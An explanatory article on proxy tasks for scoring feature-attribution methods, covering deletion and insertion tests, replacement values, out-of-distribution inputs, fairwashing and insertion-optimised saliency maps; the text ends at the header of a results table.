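# Proxy tasks for evaluating feature-attribution methods, and how inputs outside the data distribution let them be gamed

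## Feature attribution and why it is scored with proxy tasks

Feature attribution is a way to explain a single output of a machine-learning model. An attribution method takes the model and one input (a photograph, a sentence, or a row of data about a loan applicant) and returns a number for each feature of that input, meaning each pixel, word or column. A high number means that the feature mattered a lot to the output. For images, people usually draw the numbers as a heat map over the picture, called a saliency map.

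A clinician may use feature attribution to check that a model's diagnosis rests on medically relevant evidence, and a developer may use it to find a feature that the model should not be using. In the United States, a lender that refuses a loan must give the applicant its principal reasons, and *Navigating Disagreement Among Criteria for Evaluating Explanation Faithfulness* (Shanklin, Němeček and Biega, 2026) examines one bank's proposal to derive those reasons from attributions.

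Dozens of methods exist. Sarpong and Commey (2026), in *Local Additive Feature Attribution*, survey most of the following families:

- Gradient methods take the derivative of the output with respect to each feature, so a pixel scores high if a tiny change to it would move the output a lot.
- Integrated Gradients starts from a reference input, often a black image, moves in a straight line to the real input, and adds up the gradients along the way.
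- Grad-CAM, designed for convolutional image networks, uses gradients to weight the feature maps of the last convolutional layer and adds them into one coarse heat map.
- Occlusion covers one patch of the image at a time and records how far the output falls. RISE covers many random parts at once and gives each pixel, as *Explaining by Removing* (2020) describes it, the mean output over the trials in which that pixel stayed visible.
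- LIME fits a simple linear model to the outputs for many altered copies of the input and uses its coefficients as scores. SHAP borrows the Shapley value from game theory: the average change in output when a feature joins the others, over all the orders in which features could join.
- Attention weights are numbers that a transformer, the usual architecture of language models, computes while combining information from different words. Some researchers read them directly as attributions, although quite different weights can produce nearly the same output.

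These methods often disagree. Sarpong and Commey give a one-feature example, the model f(x) = 1 − e<sup>−5x</sup> at x = 1. Moving x from 0 to 1 raises the output by 0.993, and Integrated Gradients credits the feature with all of it. But the curve is nearly flat at x = 1, so the plain gradient there is only 0.034, which makes the model's only feature look almost irrelevant. A single method can also give different answers depending on its starting point. For f = x1·x2 at the point (1,1), Integrated Gradients splits the credit evenly if it starts from (0,0) and gives all of it to x2 if it starts from (1,0). Both answers are valid because they describe different comparisons. Sarpong and Commey also cite a study of real models, covering six methods and four tasks, in which the median rank correlation between two explanations of the same prediction was below 0.5. When explanations conflict, users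 need some way to decide which to trust.

### Why there is no answer key

Engineers check a classifier by comparing its outputs with known labels, but for attributions there is usually no known correct answer to compare them with. Hooker, Erhan and colleagues (2018) point out in *A Benchmark for Interpretability Methods in Deep Neural Networks* that anyone who already had the correct answer would have no use for an attribution method.

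Checking whether a saliency map looks sensible gives weak evidence that it explains the model correctly, even when the map highlights the bird in a picture of a bird. *Sanity Checks for Saliency Maps* (Adebayo, Gilmer and colleagues, 2018) compared saliency maps with the output of an edge detector, which finds outlines in an image without access to the model or its training data. Some of the maps looked strikingly similar to the edge detector's output.

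They then damaged the models in two ways. They replaced a trained network's weights with random ones, layer by layer, and they trained another network on shuffled labels, so that it could only memorise. An explanation of what a model has learned ought to change a great deal in both cases. Gradient maps and Grad-CAM maps did change. Maps from Guided Backpropagation, a gradient variant that discards negative signals during the backward pass, stayed almost the same when the weights became random. In the Integrated Gradients maps, the shape of the bird was still visible after several blocks of layers had been randomised, even though the correlation between the old and new signed scores had dropped to zero.

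Yona and Greenfeld (2021), in *Revisiting Sanity Checks for Saliency Maps*, object that some of these results may come from the particular image tasks and not from the methods. This is a fair objection to conclusions about any one method, but the case against visual inspection still holds because the edge detector doesn't use a model at all.

Judging attribution maps by eye is also unreliable because a model may be right for a bad reason, such as recognising a cow from the grass behind it. A correct map of that model should highlight the grass, but a person looking at it would probably think the map was wrong. Scoring maps against boxes that people draw around the "right" region has the same problem. Akter et al. (2026), in *Localization Gains from Explanation Regularization Should Not Be Interpreted as Faithfulness Gains*, make this point for tumour scans, where better overlap between map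 and lesion does not show that the classifier relies more on the lesion.

*Towards Faithfully Interpretable NLP Systems* (2020) distinguishes plausibility, which is how convincing an explanation is to people, from faithfulness, which is how accurately it reflects what the model did. An explanation can have either without the other. A plausible but unfaithful explanation is especially dangerous because people are unlikely to question it.

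### Proxy tasks, and how a score comes loose

*Towards A Rigorous Science of Interpretable Machine Learning* (Doshi-Velez and Kim, 2017) distinguishes three kinds of evaluation: with experts doing their real work, with lay people doing simplified tasks, and with no people at all, using proxy tasks. The score on a proxy task stands in for something nobody can measure directly, in this case whether an explanation is right. Proxy tasks are cheap and repeatable. Doshi-Velez and Kim thought them most appropriate when experiments with people had already validated the kind of model being explained, and added that once researchers have defined a proxy, they are left with an optimisation problem.

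Optimising a proxy score can make it a less reliable measure of faithfulness. Gaming here means raising the score without making the explanation more faithful, and it need not involve bad intent. For example, a researcher who tries twenty variants of a method and publishes the one with the best score may have improved only the score.

Most proxy tasks for attribution work by hiding features. The evaluator takes the map, picks the features it ranks highest, and draws up a mask, which is the pattern recording which features to keep and which to remove. A model with a fixed number of inputs cannot accept a hole, so something has to go into the gap: black, grey, blur, noise, or in text a special MASK token. This is the replacement value (many papers call it the baseline). If z is the mask, with 1 for "keep" and 0 for "remove", and r holds the replacement values, the altered input is

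x̃ = z·x + (1 − z)·r,

with the multiplication done feature by feature. The evaluator runs the model on x̃ and computes the drop in confidence, f(x) − f(x̃). If the map had picked out what mattered, the drop should be large. The deletion and insertion scores repeat this along the whole ranking, removing or restoring features a few at a time.

Researchers still evaluate attribution methods this way. *Do Feature Attributions Need Generative Flows?* (2026) compares methods for image models on nine metrics. In its removal tests, it replaces the removed parts of each image with the average colour of the training images. *Faithfulness Evaluation for Decoder-only LLM Attributions with Controlled Retained Information* (2026) lists the same family of removal scores as the common way to judge attributions for large language models.

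High scores on mathematical metrics are not always a good reason to trust an attribution method. In *What Makes for a Good Saliency Map?*, Kares, Speith and colleagues (2025) gave 166 people maps from LIME, Grad-CAM or Guided Backpropagation and asked them, among other things, to estimate how accurate an image classifier was. Trust and satisfaction did not differ between the groups. Grad-CAM helped people most, but Guided Backpropagation scored best on the mathematical metrics, even though its maps had hardly changed when Adebayo and colleagues randomised the network. Those metrics covered more than faithfulness, including how stable and how concise a map is, so the result does not show that the removal tests in particular are at fault.

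Measures of faithfulness also conflict with each other. Shanklin and colleagues proved that, for any two of three standard measures, there is a model and a pair of explanations that the two measures rank in opposite order.

Much of this stems from a problem with x̃ itself. An input is out-of-distribution if it does not come from the training distribution, the population of inputs from which the model's training examples were drawn. Hase, Xie and Bansal (2021), in *The Out-of-Distribution Problem in Explainability and Search Methods for Feature Importance Explanations*, point out that the inputs in removal tests are generally out-of-distribution, because they contain values that were absent from the training data, such as the MASK token. A photograph with most of its pixels painted grey is another example. The model will still return a confident-looking number for it.

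As early as 2017, *Axiomatic Attribution for Deep Networks*, which introduced Integrated Gradients, reported that no empirical test its authors could think of was able to separate the side effects of altering the data from faults in the model or the attribution method. They argued from axioms instead, but most of the field continued to use empirical tests.

### Four models that fit the same data

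A small example shows what goes wrong. Suppose the data have two binary features, x1 and x2, and only two inputs ever occur: (0,0), with label 0, and (1,1), with label 1. Four simple models fit these data perfectly: x1, x2, x1 AND x2, and x1 OR x2.

Suppose the input is (1,1) and the explanation is "x1 mattered". We can test this explanation by removing x1 and measuring how far the output falls. We remove x1 by setting it to 0, which gives the input (0,1).

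| Model | Output at (0,0) | Output at (1,1) | Output at (0,1) | Output at (1,0) | Drop when x1 becomes 0 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| x1 | 0 | 1 | 0 | 1 | 1 |
| x2 | 0 | 1 | 1 | 0 | 0 |
| AND | 0 | 1 | 0 | 0 | 1 |
| OR | 0 | 1 | 1 | 1 | 0 |

The test works for the first two models, where the explanation scores 1 if it is true and 0 if it is false. AND and OR are harder to judge. Under AND, the output needs x1, so removing it gives a drop of 1. Under OR, removing either feature gives a drop of 0, as if neither mattered, because the other feature is enough on its own. A test that keeps x1 and removes x2 reverses both results, since x1 alone is enough for OR but not for AND.

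The four models agree in the (0,0) column and in the (1,1) column, so no test that stays within the data can tell them apart. Replacing x1 with a value that occurs naturally with the rest of the input doesn't help, because the only value of x1 that occurs with x2 = 1 is 1. The input (1,1) is unchanged, and the drop is 0 for every model, including the one that consists only of x1. Only an input absent from the data, (0,1) or (1,0), can separate the four. *True to the Model or True to the Data?* (2020) treats the choice between the two kinds of input as a matter of purpose. Queries on "impossible data points" suit someone who wants to know how a particular model behaves, while realistic replacements suit someone interested in the correlations in the data.

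The second lesson, by contrast, is that a model with perfect accuracy can get any score the test can give. The drop in the last column is 1 minus the output at (0,1), which the training data do not constrain. The data fix the model's output at two points and leave it open at the other two. Each open output can be 0 or 1, so there are four possible models, and the table lists all of them.

In practice, accidents of training often determine the open values. Logistic regression, for example, computes a weighted sum w1·x1 + w2·x2 + b and turns it into a probability. Since x1 equals x2 in every training example, each step of ordinary gradient descent changes both weights by the same amount, so the gap between them stays what it was at the random start. If w1 started larger, removing x1 will hurt performance more than removing x2, and the test will rank x1 first. With another random seed, the ranking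 could be reversed. Adding the usual penalty on large weights shrinks the gap by an amount that depends on a setting the engineer chooses.

The drop is still a true fact about the model, since AND does output 0 at (0,1). Hase and colleagues accept that for a single trained model there is no ambiguity about what caused the drop, because someone replaced the features and the output changed. They object to how people interpret the number. People expect an attribution to reflect what the model learned from data to count as evidence, but on out-of-distribution inputs it also reflects the random seed and the designer's choices. Their objection seems right, because telling the models apart requires querying them at (0,1), where training never supervised the output.

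Anders, Pasliev and colleagues (2020), in *Fairwashing Explanations with Off-Manifold Detergent*, proved a general version. Real data tend to lie on a surface of d dimensions within the D-dimensional space of all possible inputs. Training determines how a model behaves along this surface but does not constrain it in the far more numerous directions pointing off the surface. They showed that for any classifier and any target map, there is a second classifier that agrees with the original on all the data and whose gradient map, after rescaling, matches the target to within a mean squared error of d/D.

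They use the example of a bank whose model gives the applicant's gender a weight of 0.9 and income a weight of 0.1. The bank adds a third column, taxes paid, which is always 0.4 times income. Because 0.4·income − taxes is then zero for every applicant, the bank can add a thousand times that quantity to the model without changing any decisions. The weights become 0.9 for gender, 400.1 for income and −1000 for taxes. A correctly computed gradient explanation now attributes the model's output almost entirely to income and taxes.

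Accurate models can differ in which features matter most to their predictions, even when nobody has deliberately manipulated them. *Selective Ensembles for Consistent Predictions* (2021) found that, on a German credit-risk dataset, models of similar accuracy that differed only in random choices during training agreed on average on fewer than two of their five most important features.

### What an exploit can act on

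Someone can raise the score on a removal test by changing the attribution map, the model, or the information that the mask carries.

The attribution map is the easiest part to manipulate, because an explainer can search directly for the set of features whose removal produces the biggest drop in the model's output. This search is harmless with two features, but with fifty thousand pixels it covers an enormous number of inputs unlike the training data, and it will select whichever of these happen to affect the output most.

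The data don't constrain the model's outputs at (0,1) and (1,0). A developer can therefore leave the attribution map alone and set those outputs to whatever makes the explanations score well, without changing the model's accuracy on real data.

The choice of which features to hide can itself reveal the label, because that choice can depend on the class. Suppose an explainer hides x1 whenever the label is 1 and x2 whenever the label is 0, leaving a visible blank. The position of the blank then reveals the label, whatever the value of the remaining feature. A model trained on inputs masked this way can learn to predict the label from the blank's position, and a test that rewards correct predictions from the remaining features will give the explainer a perfect score.

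## Deletion and insertion: how the replacement value decides the ranking

Deletion and insertion are the most popular removal tests for image models. They grew out of a test on binary images, in which the evaluator removes a pixel by flipping it to its only other value. Samek, Binder and colleagues (2015), in *Evaluating the visualization of what a Deep Neural Network has learned*, extended this test to colour photographs. They altered regions of each image in order of importance and compared three kinds of heat map on three large photo collections. Layer-wise relevance propagation (LRP) did best. It passes the model's output score back through the network, dividing it at each layer among the neurons that contributed to it, until every pixel has a share. But a colour pixel has no single opposite value, so the evaluator had to choose what to replace it with.

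*RISE* (Petsiuk, Das and Saenko, 2018) introduced the RISE attribution method and defined the deletion and insertion scores that researchers use today.

### The two procedures

Take an image x with n pixels, a saliency map that ranks them, and a replacement image r. The deletion test has four steps:

1. Run the model on x and record its confidence in the class it predicts.
2. Swap the highest-ranked pixels for the corresponding pixels of r, and record the confidence again.
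3. Continue down the ranking until nothing of x is left.
4. Plot confidence against the fraction of pixels removed, and compute the area under the curve.

If the map ranks the important pixels highest, confidence should drop sharply early on, so a lower deletion score is better. Insertion starts from r and restores the pixels of x, highest-ranked first. Confidence should then rise early, so a higher insertion score is better.

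Let z<sub>k</sub> be the mask that is 1 on the k highest-ranked pixels and 0 elsewhere. After k pixels, the two tests show the model these images:

- deletion: (1 − z<sub>k</sub>)·x + z<sub>k</sub>·r
- insertion: z<sub>k</sub>·x + (1 − z<sub>k</sub>)·r

With many steps, each score is very close to the plain average of the model's output over k = 0, 1, …, n.

Petsiuk and colleagues used a different replacement image for each test. For insertion, they started from a heavily blurred copy of the photograph. They explain that the classifier might mistake an oval of restored pixels on a plain canvas for a balloon, and that blurring reduces the sharp edges that cause such mistakes. For deletion, they set pixels to zero, because a good classifier can often identify the content of a small blurred patch from its surroundings, and they wanted to "fool the classifier as quickly as possible". This is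 a strange aim for a test of faithfulness, since an unfamiliar image can lower a model's confidence even when it still contains the evidence the model was using.

On ResNet-50, a standard convolutional image classifier, RISE scored 0.108 on deletion and 0.727 on insertion. LIME scored 0.122 and 0.694, and Grad-CAM 0.123 and 0.677. RISE makes its maps by dimming random parts of the image to zero. The deletion test also sets pixels to zero, which could give RISE an advantage.

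### A linear model is enough to change the winner

Suppose a model computes f = 2·x1 + x2, so its output for the input (1, 3) is 5. An attribution map can rank either feature first. One evaluator replaces removed features with zero, and another replaces them with their training-data averages, which are 0 for x1 and 2.5 for x2.

| Replacement values | Ranked first | Outputs during deletion | Average (low is good) | Outputs during insertion | Average (high is good) |
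|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| zero (0, 0) | x1 | 5, 3, 0 | 2.67 | 0, 2, 5 | 2.33 |
| zero (0, 0) | x2 | 5, 2, 0 | 2.33 | 0, 3, 5 | 2.67 |
| means (0, 2.5) | x1 | 5, 3, 2.5 | 3.50 | 2.5, 4.5, 5 | 4.00 |
| means (0, 2.5) | x2 | 5, 4.5, 2.5 | 4.00 | 2.5, 3, 5 | 3.50 |

Both tests give the better score to the map that ranks x2 first when the replacement values are zeros, and to the map that ranks x1 first when they are means. The plain gradient is (2, 1), which ranks x1 first. Multiplying the gradient by the input, another common method, gives (2, 3), which ranks x2 first. The plain gradient therefore scores better than gradient times input with means, but worse with zeros.

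In a linear model with weights w, replacing feature i's value x<sub>i</sub> with r<sub>i</sub> lowers the output by w<sub>i</sub>(x<sub>i</sub> − r<sub>i</sub>), regardless of which other features have been replaced. Each drop lasts for the rest of the deletion test, so the best ranking puts the features with the largest drops first. This ranking depends on r, and it is the same one that Integrated Gradients produces with r as its baseline. An evaluator who chooses a replacement value therefore also chooses which baseline gives Integrated Gradients its best score.

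The two evaluators make different comparisons. x2 contributes 3 of the 5 points compared with an input of zeros, but only 0.5 compared with a typical input, because 3 is an unremarkable value for x2. This difference doesn't come from strange behaviour outside the training distribution, since a linear model follows the same rule everywhere. A more realistic replacement value would not settle which comparison the user wants.

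In deep networks, too, attribution maps score better when they are computed with the same fill that the test uses. Blücher, Vielhaben and Strodthoff (2024), in *Decoupling Pixel Flipping and Occlusion Strategy for Consistent XAI Benchmarks*, computed Shapley values using several ways of filling in removed pixels, then tested them with each of those fills. Using the same fill for both almost always gave the best result or came very close to it. When the test extended the surrounding colours into the removed area, matching Shapley values scored 0.47 on their combined measure, where higher is better, and Shapley values computed with the mean colour scored 0.40. The mismatched version still beat LRP, which scored 0.35, so in this case matching inflated the score but did not decide the order of the main methods.

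A match like this may also affect current comparisons. In *Do Feature Attributions Need Generative Flows?*, a version of Integrated Gradients that averages over many random-noise starting images came first among 15 methods on seven of nine metrics. The noise is centred on mid-grey, which is probably closer than the usual black starting image to the average colour that fills the gaps in the removal tests. Part of the improvement on those tests could therefore come from the match.

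### A sign error in the case of noise

In *Back to the Baseline*, Picard, Boissin and colleagues (2024) set out to prove in general that the best attribution method for a linear model depends on the replacement value. They show that when this value is zero, gradient times input, Integrated Gradients, occlusion and RISE all rank the features of a linear model by w<sub>i</sub>·x<sub>i</sub> and achieve the best possible deletion score. This result is correct and confirms that the deletion test with zeros suits RISE.

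Their other result concerns an evaluator who keeps the feature and adds random noise to it, drawn uniformly between 0 and 1. They conclude that the best methods are then the plain gradient and SmoothGrad, which averages the gradient over noisy copies of the input. But this conclusion has the wrong sign. The noise averages +½, so adding it to feature i changes the expected output by +½w<sub>i</sub>, which is an increase when the weight is positive.

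In the example above, disturbing x1 first gives expected outputs of 5, 6 and 6.5, while disturbing x2 first gives 5, 5.5 and 6.5. A low deletion score is good, so x2 should come first, but the gradient ranks x1 first. In general, ranking features from the highest signed weight to the lowest gives the worst possible deletion score under this kind of noise. The proof is wrong because it reuses a step that holds when features are replaced with zeros, which subtracts w<sub>i</sub>·x<sub>i</sub> from the output, whereas the noise adds to the output. With noise centred on zero, the expected output would not change and every ranking would tie.

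The mistake barely weakens their wider claim, because the comparison of zeros with means already shows that the top-ranked method can change in a linear model. It also doesn't affect their experiments, which replace pixels with noise instead of adding noise to them. On average, replacement noise has the same effect on a linear model as a constant replacement value.

### Eleven replacement values on photographs

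For the experiments, Picard and colleagues computed deletion scores for more than 15 attribution methods on a ResNet-50, using over 2,000 photographs from ImageNet, a standard collection of labelled images. They changed only the replacement value. Across their tests they used eleven:

- single colours: zero, the average or median colour of the dataset, the average colour of the image, or a random colour;
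- noise, drawn either from a uniform or from a normal distribution;
- the image's own pixels, shuffled across the whole picture or within a small area;
- versions of the image with part of its frequency information scrambled.

In deletion tests by Blücher and colleagues, the ranking of attribution methods changed greatly with the replacement value. When they filled the gaps with pieces of other training images, Integrated Gradients came first, ahead of LRP and the plain gradient. When they used a diffusion model, a type of image generator, to paint in the missing parts, Integrated Gradients came last of the three. With the most disruptive fills in their study, a random ranking of the image's parts outscored the established methods, so the test was clearly measuring something other than faithfulness.

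Researchers can therefore report only the settings in which their own method wins. *From Flexibility to Manipulation* (2024) treats this as an attack on the evaluation and proposes ranking methods across many settings as a defence. This makes it harder to pick a convenient setting, but someone still has to choose which settings to include, and an average of results from poor replacement values may also be poor.

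Insertion looked much better at first, because the ranking stayed fairly stable when Picard and colleagues ran it on 14,000 explanations with the same eleven replacement values. To find out why, they measured how far each altered image was from the training data, using the distance between its activations near the end of the classifier and those of the nearest training example. A large distance means that the model represents the altered image differently from every training image. Using the model's own activations is sensible, because an image that is unusual for one model may not be for another. Blücher and colleagues found that one ResNet-50 quickly lost confidence as flat patches of average colour covered an image, while another ResNet-50, whose training had included heavily altered images, remained confident.

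By this measure, 80% of the insertion score came from images far out of distribution, while 80% of the deletion score came from images that were mostly still close to the training data. This is because deletion starts with a real photograph and confidence usually falls fast, so most of the area under the curve comes from the first few steps. Insertion starts with an image made entirely of replacement values.

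Picard and colleagues suggest that insertion favours maps that bring the image back into the data distribution in the fewest steps. This would help a method regardless of the replacement value, which would explain why the ranking hardly changes. Their measurements are consistent with this explanation but don't prove it, because they show where the score accumulates but not why each map scored as it did. If insertion mostly rewards a quick return to the distribution, its stable rankings are not evidence of faithfulness, and a method could score well by optimising for that return directly. On a vision transformer, however, which processes an image as a sequence of patches, the insertion ranking varied somewhat with the replacement value, and the deletion ranking varied as much as before.

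### The search for a neutral replacement

An ideal replacement value would remove the information in a region without making the image strange. Setting pixels to zero often fails to remove the information. *Faithfulness Under the Distribution* (Zhu, Jin and colleagues, 2026) gives the example of a classifier that distinguishes black cats from white cats. Zero is black in many image formats, so setting part of a black cat to zero leaves it black and may make the model more confident. Picard and colleagues also tested their ResNet on images made only of replacement values. The model confidently predicted a class for most of the types of value they tried.

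They then measured how far each replacement value lowered the model's logits (the raw class scores that the model turns into probabilities) and how far the resulting image was from the nearest training example. The values that removed more information also moved the image further out of distribution, and none of the standard choices did well on both measures.

Inpainting, in which another model fills the gap with realistic content, can put back the evidence that the evaluator wanted to remove. Picard and colleagues describe a classifier that recognises huskies by the snow behind them. A faithful map of this classifier ranks the snow first. When the evaluator removes the snow, the inpainting model paints it back because the rest of the image shows a husky in a winter scene. Confidence stays high, so the correct map gets a bad score. When the evaluator later removes the dog, the inpainting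 model may fill that space with snow as well, adding more of the evidence that the classifier uses. Picard and colleagues also show two quite different masks, one scattered at random and one structured, from which a diffusion model reconstructs almost the same picture. Maps that produced these two masks would then get the same deletion score.

Zhu and colleagues try to prevent this with a method called FUD. It keeps the pixels that the map ranks highest, fills the rest with noise, and repeatedly adjusts that noise. A diffusion model makes the picture more realistic, while the gradient of the classifier under test moves it away from the original class, so that the filled-in area should not add new evidence for that class. The evaluator then measures how much of the classifier's confidence in the original class remains.

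FUD produces more realistic images than the insertion and deletion tests. Zhu and colleagues tested this with an automatic detector that tried to tell altered images from ordinary ones, where a score of 0.5 means guessing and 1 means perfect separation. With a ResNet-50, the detector scored 0.897 on images from the insertion and deletion tests and 0.686 on images from FUD, which is still better than chance. Confidence also fell more steadily as FUD removed features, but a wrong ranking can produce a smooth curve too.

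FUD pushes the image away from its original class by using the model's gradients to choose content that lowers the model's confidence, so a drop may reflect the new content as much as the missing features. Zhu and colleagues acknowledge a version of this problem. They don't score images that keep only the unimportant features, partly because the push would then amplify adversarial effects, meaning changes that mislead the model without altering the picture's real content. FUD also takes a few seconds per image, while painting pixels black takes almost no time.

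Picard and colleagues take the opposite approach and use a replacement that ignores the photograph altogether but is specific to the model. They borrow a technique called feature visualisation, which adjusts an artificial image until it produces some chosen activity inside a network. Usually the goal is to excite a neuron strongly. Here the goal is an image that makes the activations entering the last layer as close to zero as possible, so that the last layer has nothing to work with except its fixed bias terms. To keep the image reasonably natural, they hold the strength m of each spatial frequency at its average in the dataset and adjust only the phases φ, which control where the patterns fall. The search minimises

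‖h(F<sup>−1</sup>(m·e<sup>iφ</sup>))‖²,

where F<sup>−1</sup> turns frequencies back into an image and h gives the activations entering the last layer.

This replacement removed information more efficiently than the standard ones while staying closer to the training data. However, much of that success follows from its design. If the activations are close to zero, the logits contain little besides the bias terms, so the replacement will score well on removing information. It will also score well on distance, because the distance between an image with zero activations and the training data can't exceed the norm of the smallest training activations. Neither measure tests whether the resulting ranking of attribution methods is right.

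The search may also stop at an image that is not the best available, as Picard and colleagues acknowledge. Each model needs its own replacement image, which makes scores hard to compare between models. The search considers only the complete artificial image, but nearly every step of a deletion test mixes that image with a photograph, and a patch that is neutral on its own may not be neutral in the middle of a photographed dog.

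### Combining the two scores

Deletion and insertion can also disagree. Akter et al. compared an ordinary tumour classifier with one they had trained to give more consistent Grad-CAM maps. The new model scored better on insertion (0.78 against 0.73) but worse on deletion, where lower is better (0.41 against 0.36). Neither gap was larger than the typical variation between splits of the patients, so neither score gives much reason to prefer one model.

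Blücher and colleagues hoped to resolve such conflicts by combining the scores. They tested several methods on 100 ImageNet photographs in 40 set-ups, which differed in the fill, the number of patches and the version of ResNet-50. They got 17 different rankings of the methods when they removed the most important patches first, and 23 when they removed the least important first. Removing the least important first passes through the same images as insertion, but in reverse.

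They trace much of this disagreement to what happens when patches disappear in random order. If the fill is very disruptive, even random removal brings confidence close to zero. A good map then has little room to do better on deletion, but plenty of room to do better on insertion. With a gentle fill the situation reverses. Their remedy, the symmetric relevance gain, is simply

insertion score − deletion score.

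A random ranking of features gets a combined score of zero on average, however disruptive the replacement value. Across the 40 set-ups, the combined score produced only 7 different rankings of the methods, and these disagreed only on the order of neighbouring, low-ranked methods. The score of a single method was also much steadier, with the variance for LRP falling from about 0.011 on deletion to 0.0005 on the combined score.

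Picard and colleagues dispute that this solves the problem. They computed the combined score for 12 attribution methods and 10 replacement values and found it as unstable as the separate scores. They think Blücher and colleagues got consistent rankings because none of their fills removed a lot of information.

The linear example supports Picard and colleagues on the main point. With zeros as replacement values, the map that ranks x2 first has a combined score of 2.67 − 2.33 = +0.33, and the map that ranks x1 first gets −0.33. With means, the map that ranks x1 first gets +0.50 and the other gets −0.50, so the winner still depends on the replacement value. Subtracting one score from the other corrects for how disruptive a replacement value is overall, which probably explains the improvement across the 40 set-ups. But r also determines how much each feature appears to contribute, through w<sub>i</sub>(x<sub>i</sub>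 − r<sub>i</sub>), and the subtraction does not correct for this.

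## Saliency maps optimised for the insertion score

A researcher can also search for the map that scores best on the test without changing the replacement value or any other part of it. Zhang and McMillan (2025) did this for the insertion score in *Beyond Output Faithfulness*, using ordinary image classifiers with fixed weights. Their maps beat every established method in the comparison by a wide margin. They then examined the classifiers' internal activations to find out where the extra confidence came from.

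### Searching for the best insertion curve

The insertion score depends only on the order in which pixels appear. Fifty thousand pixels have too many possible orders to try, and gradient descent can't adjust an order directly because there are no intermediate steps between one order and another. Zhang and McMillan's method, Ensemble Quantile Optimization (EQO), avoids this problem by using soft masks, which give each pixel a value between 0 and 1. A value of 0.3, for example, blends 30% photograph with 70% replacement colour.

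EQO builds five of these masks, which keep about 10%, 30%, 50%, 70% and 90% of the image. For a mask α that should keep a share s of the n pixels, it minimises

L(α) = −f(α·x + (1 − α)·r) + β·|Σα − s·n|.

Here f is the model's logit for the class it predicted on the original photograph. The first term falls as the blended image pushes that logit up. The second term is a penalty for keeping more or less of the image than the mask's share allows, with β set to 0.1. The full procedure has four steps:

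1. Optimise the 10% mask for 100 gradient steps.
2. Build the 30% mask on top of it, allowing pixel values to rise but never to fall below their value in the 10% mask.
3. Build the 50%, 70% and 90% masks in the same way, so that each mask contains the one before it.
4. Average the five masks and rank the pixels by their average.

A pixel that is fully visible in all five masks gets an average of 1. A pixel that first appears in the 30% mask gets 0.8, and one that appears only in the 90% mask gets 0.2. These averages rank the pixels, and the standard insertion test scores that ranking by showing or hiding each pixel completely.

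During the search, the fill r was a random solid colour that changed at every step, while the final test filled the gaps with zeros. The maps therefore did not have the advantage that Blücher and colleagues found when an attribution method and its test share the same fill.

On 3,000 ImageNet photographs and a ResNet-50, EQO scored 0.849 on insertion, which means the model's confidence averaged about 85% over the whole test, including the early steps when most of the image was blank. The best of the established methods, the Shapley-based FG-VCE, scored 0.566. But EQO also had the worst deletion score in the comparison, 0.207, while the worst established methods scored 0.149.

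A map can do well on insertion and badly on deletion without being wrong. In the OR model described earlier, revealing one feature gives full output and removing one changes nothing. A photograph can contain redundant evidence too, and Zhang and McMillan accept that a map of one small but distinctive part of an object may be faithful. The scores alone can't show whether EQO found such parts or patterns that happen to raise the model's output.

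### Predictions from a black image

The black-input test checks whether the search can produce a prediction without a photograph. Zhang and McMillan credit it to *Interpretable and Fine-Grained Visual Explanations for Convolutional Neural Networks* (2019). That paper had already described "adversarial evidence" as a major concern for maps made by optimisation. The term means faulty evidence created by computing the explanation.

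The test replaces the photograph with a completely black image and runs the search once for every class except the one the model already predicts for black, or 999 times for an ImageNet model. The search succeeds if the model's top prediction becomes the requested class, and each success counts as a failure for the method.

A mask can do this with a black image because the replacement value is zero after the model's usual preprocessing, which corresponds to the average colour of the training images rather than black. By blending the two colours, the mask can draw any pattern in the shades between them. All the evidence for the requested class then comes from the mask.

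EQO succeeded for 92.8% of the requested classes on AlexNet, 94.7% on VGG16, 97.1% on ResNet-50, 97.9% on GoogLeNet and 100% on ConvNeXt-Tiny, all of which are convolutional networks. On DeiT-Small, a vision transformer, it succeeded for 99.5%.

This is strong evidence that the search can create confidence artificially. It doesn't prove that the search did so on any particular photograph, because the photographs also contained real evidence. The test works only for methods that can optimise towards a requested class, and Zhang and McMillan did not report rates for established methods such as Grad-CAM.

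### Removing the channels behind the original prediction

To study real photographs, Zhang and McMillan checked whether a map's insertion score depends on the same internal features as the original prediction. They worked with channels, which are the separate feature maps that a layer of a convolutional network computes. For each photograph they did the following:

1. Run the model on the untouched photograph and record its confidence.
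2. Set each channel of a late layer to zero in turn, and keep the one whose removal lowers confidence most at zero.
3. Repeat with the remaining channels until confidence has fallen to half its original value. Call the removed channels S.
4. Run the insertion test twice, once normally and once with S held at zero throughout.

The measure is the ratio

ρ = insertion score with S removed / normal insertion score.

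A low ρ means the score depended on the channels behind the original prediction, while a ρ close to 1 means the model became just as confident without them. S comes from the untouched photograph, so it is the same for every attribution method.

For EQO, ρ was 0.793 on VGG16 and 0.822 on ResNet-50, while the established methods in the main comparison ranged from 0.357 to 0.457. As a control, Zhang and McMillan removed the same number of channels at random from VGG16, and ρ stayed at about 0.995 for every method. The choice of channels, rather than their number, therefore caused the large falls in ρ for the established methods.

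Zhang and McMillan call this failure "pathway rerouting" because they take a high ρ to mean that the altered image reached the same class through different internal features. However, ρ could also be high if the image activated some of the original features more strongly. Suppose a model has two channels, h1 and h2, and its confidence is the logistic function of h1 + h2 − 2. The original photograph gives h1 = 4 and h2 = 1, so confidence is 0.95. Removing h1 lowers it to 0.27, and S contains only h1. If an altered image gives h1 = 4 and h2 = 6, confidence is almost 1, and removing h1 only lowers it to 0.98. ρ is therefore 0.98, even though h2 also supported the original prediction.

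Two further results make it unlikely that this explains the whole effect. When Zhang and McMillan removed more channels of VGG16, until confidence fell to a quarter of its original value, EQO's ratio was still 0.73, while no other method's exceeded 0.28. They also compared the activations during the insertion test with those from the untouched photograph. On VGG16 the cosine similarity was 0.34 for EQO and 0.64 for Grad-CAM++, a variant of Grad-CAM. Cosine similarity ignores overall size, so the low value for EQO means that the pattern of activity had changed, not just its strength.

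EQO stands out because it combines unfamiliar activations with confidence that stays high without S. Low similarity alone would prove little, since Integrated Gradients had an even lower similarity (0.26) with a poor insertion score and an ordinary ρ of 0.36.

### ClipGrad, a filter on the search

Zhang and McMillan repair EQO by restricting how the search may improve the score. As the gradient passes backwards through the network to the mask, their filter, ClipGrad, compares each unit's current activation with its value on the untouched photograph. If the step would push the activation further from that value, ClipGrad sets the unit's gradient to zero; otherwise it leaves the gradient unchanged. ClipGrad does not alter the model's weights or forward computation.

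This strict version, Value Matching, blocks movement away from the original value in both directions. A looser version, Inactivated Binary Matching, only stops the search from switching on units that were inactive on the original photograph. The results for ResNet-50 on ImageNet were as follows, with the difference between the two scores added:

| Method | Insertion (high is good) | Deletion (low is good) | Insertion − deletion | ρ | Black-input rate |
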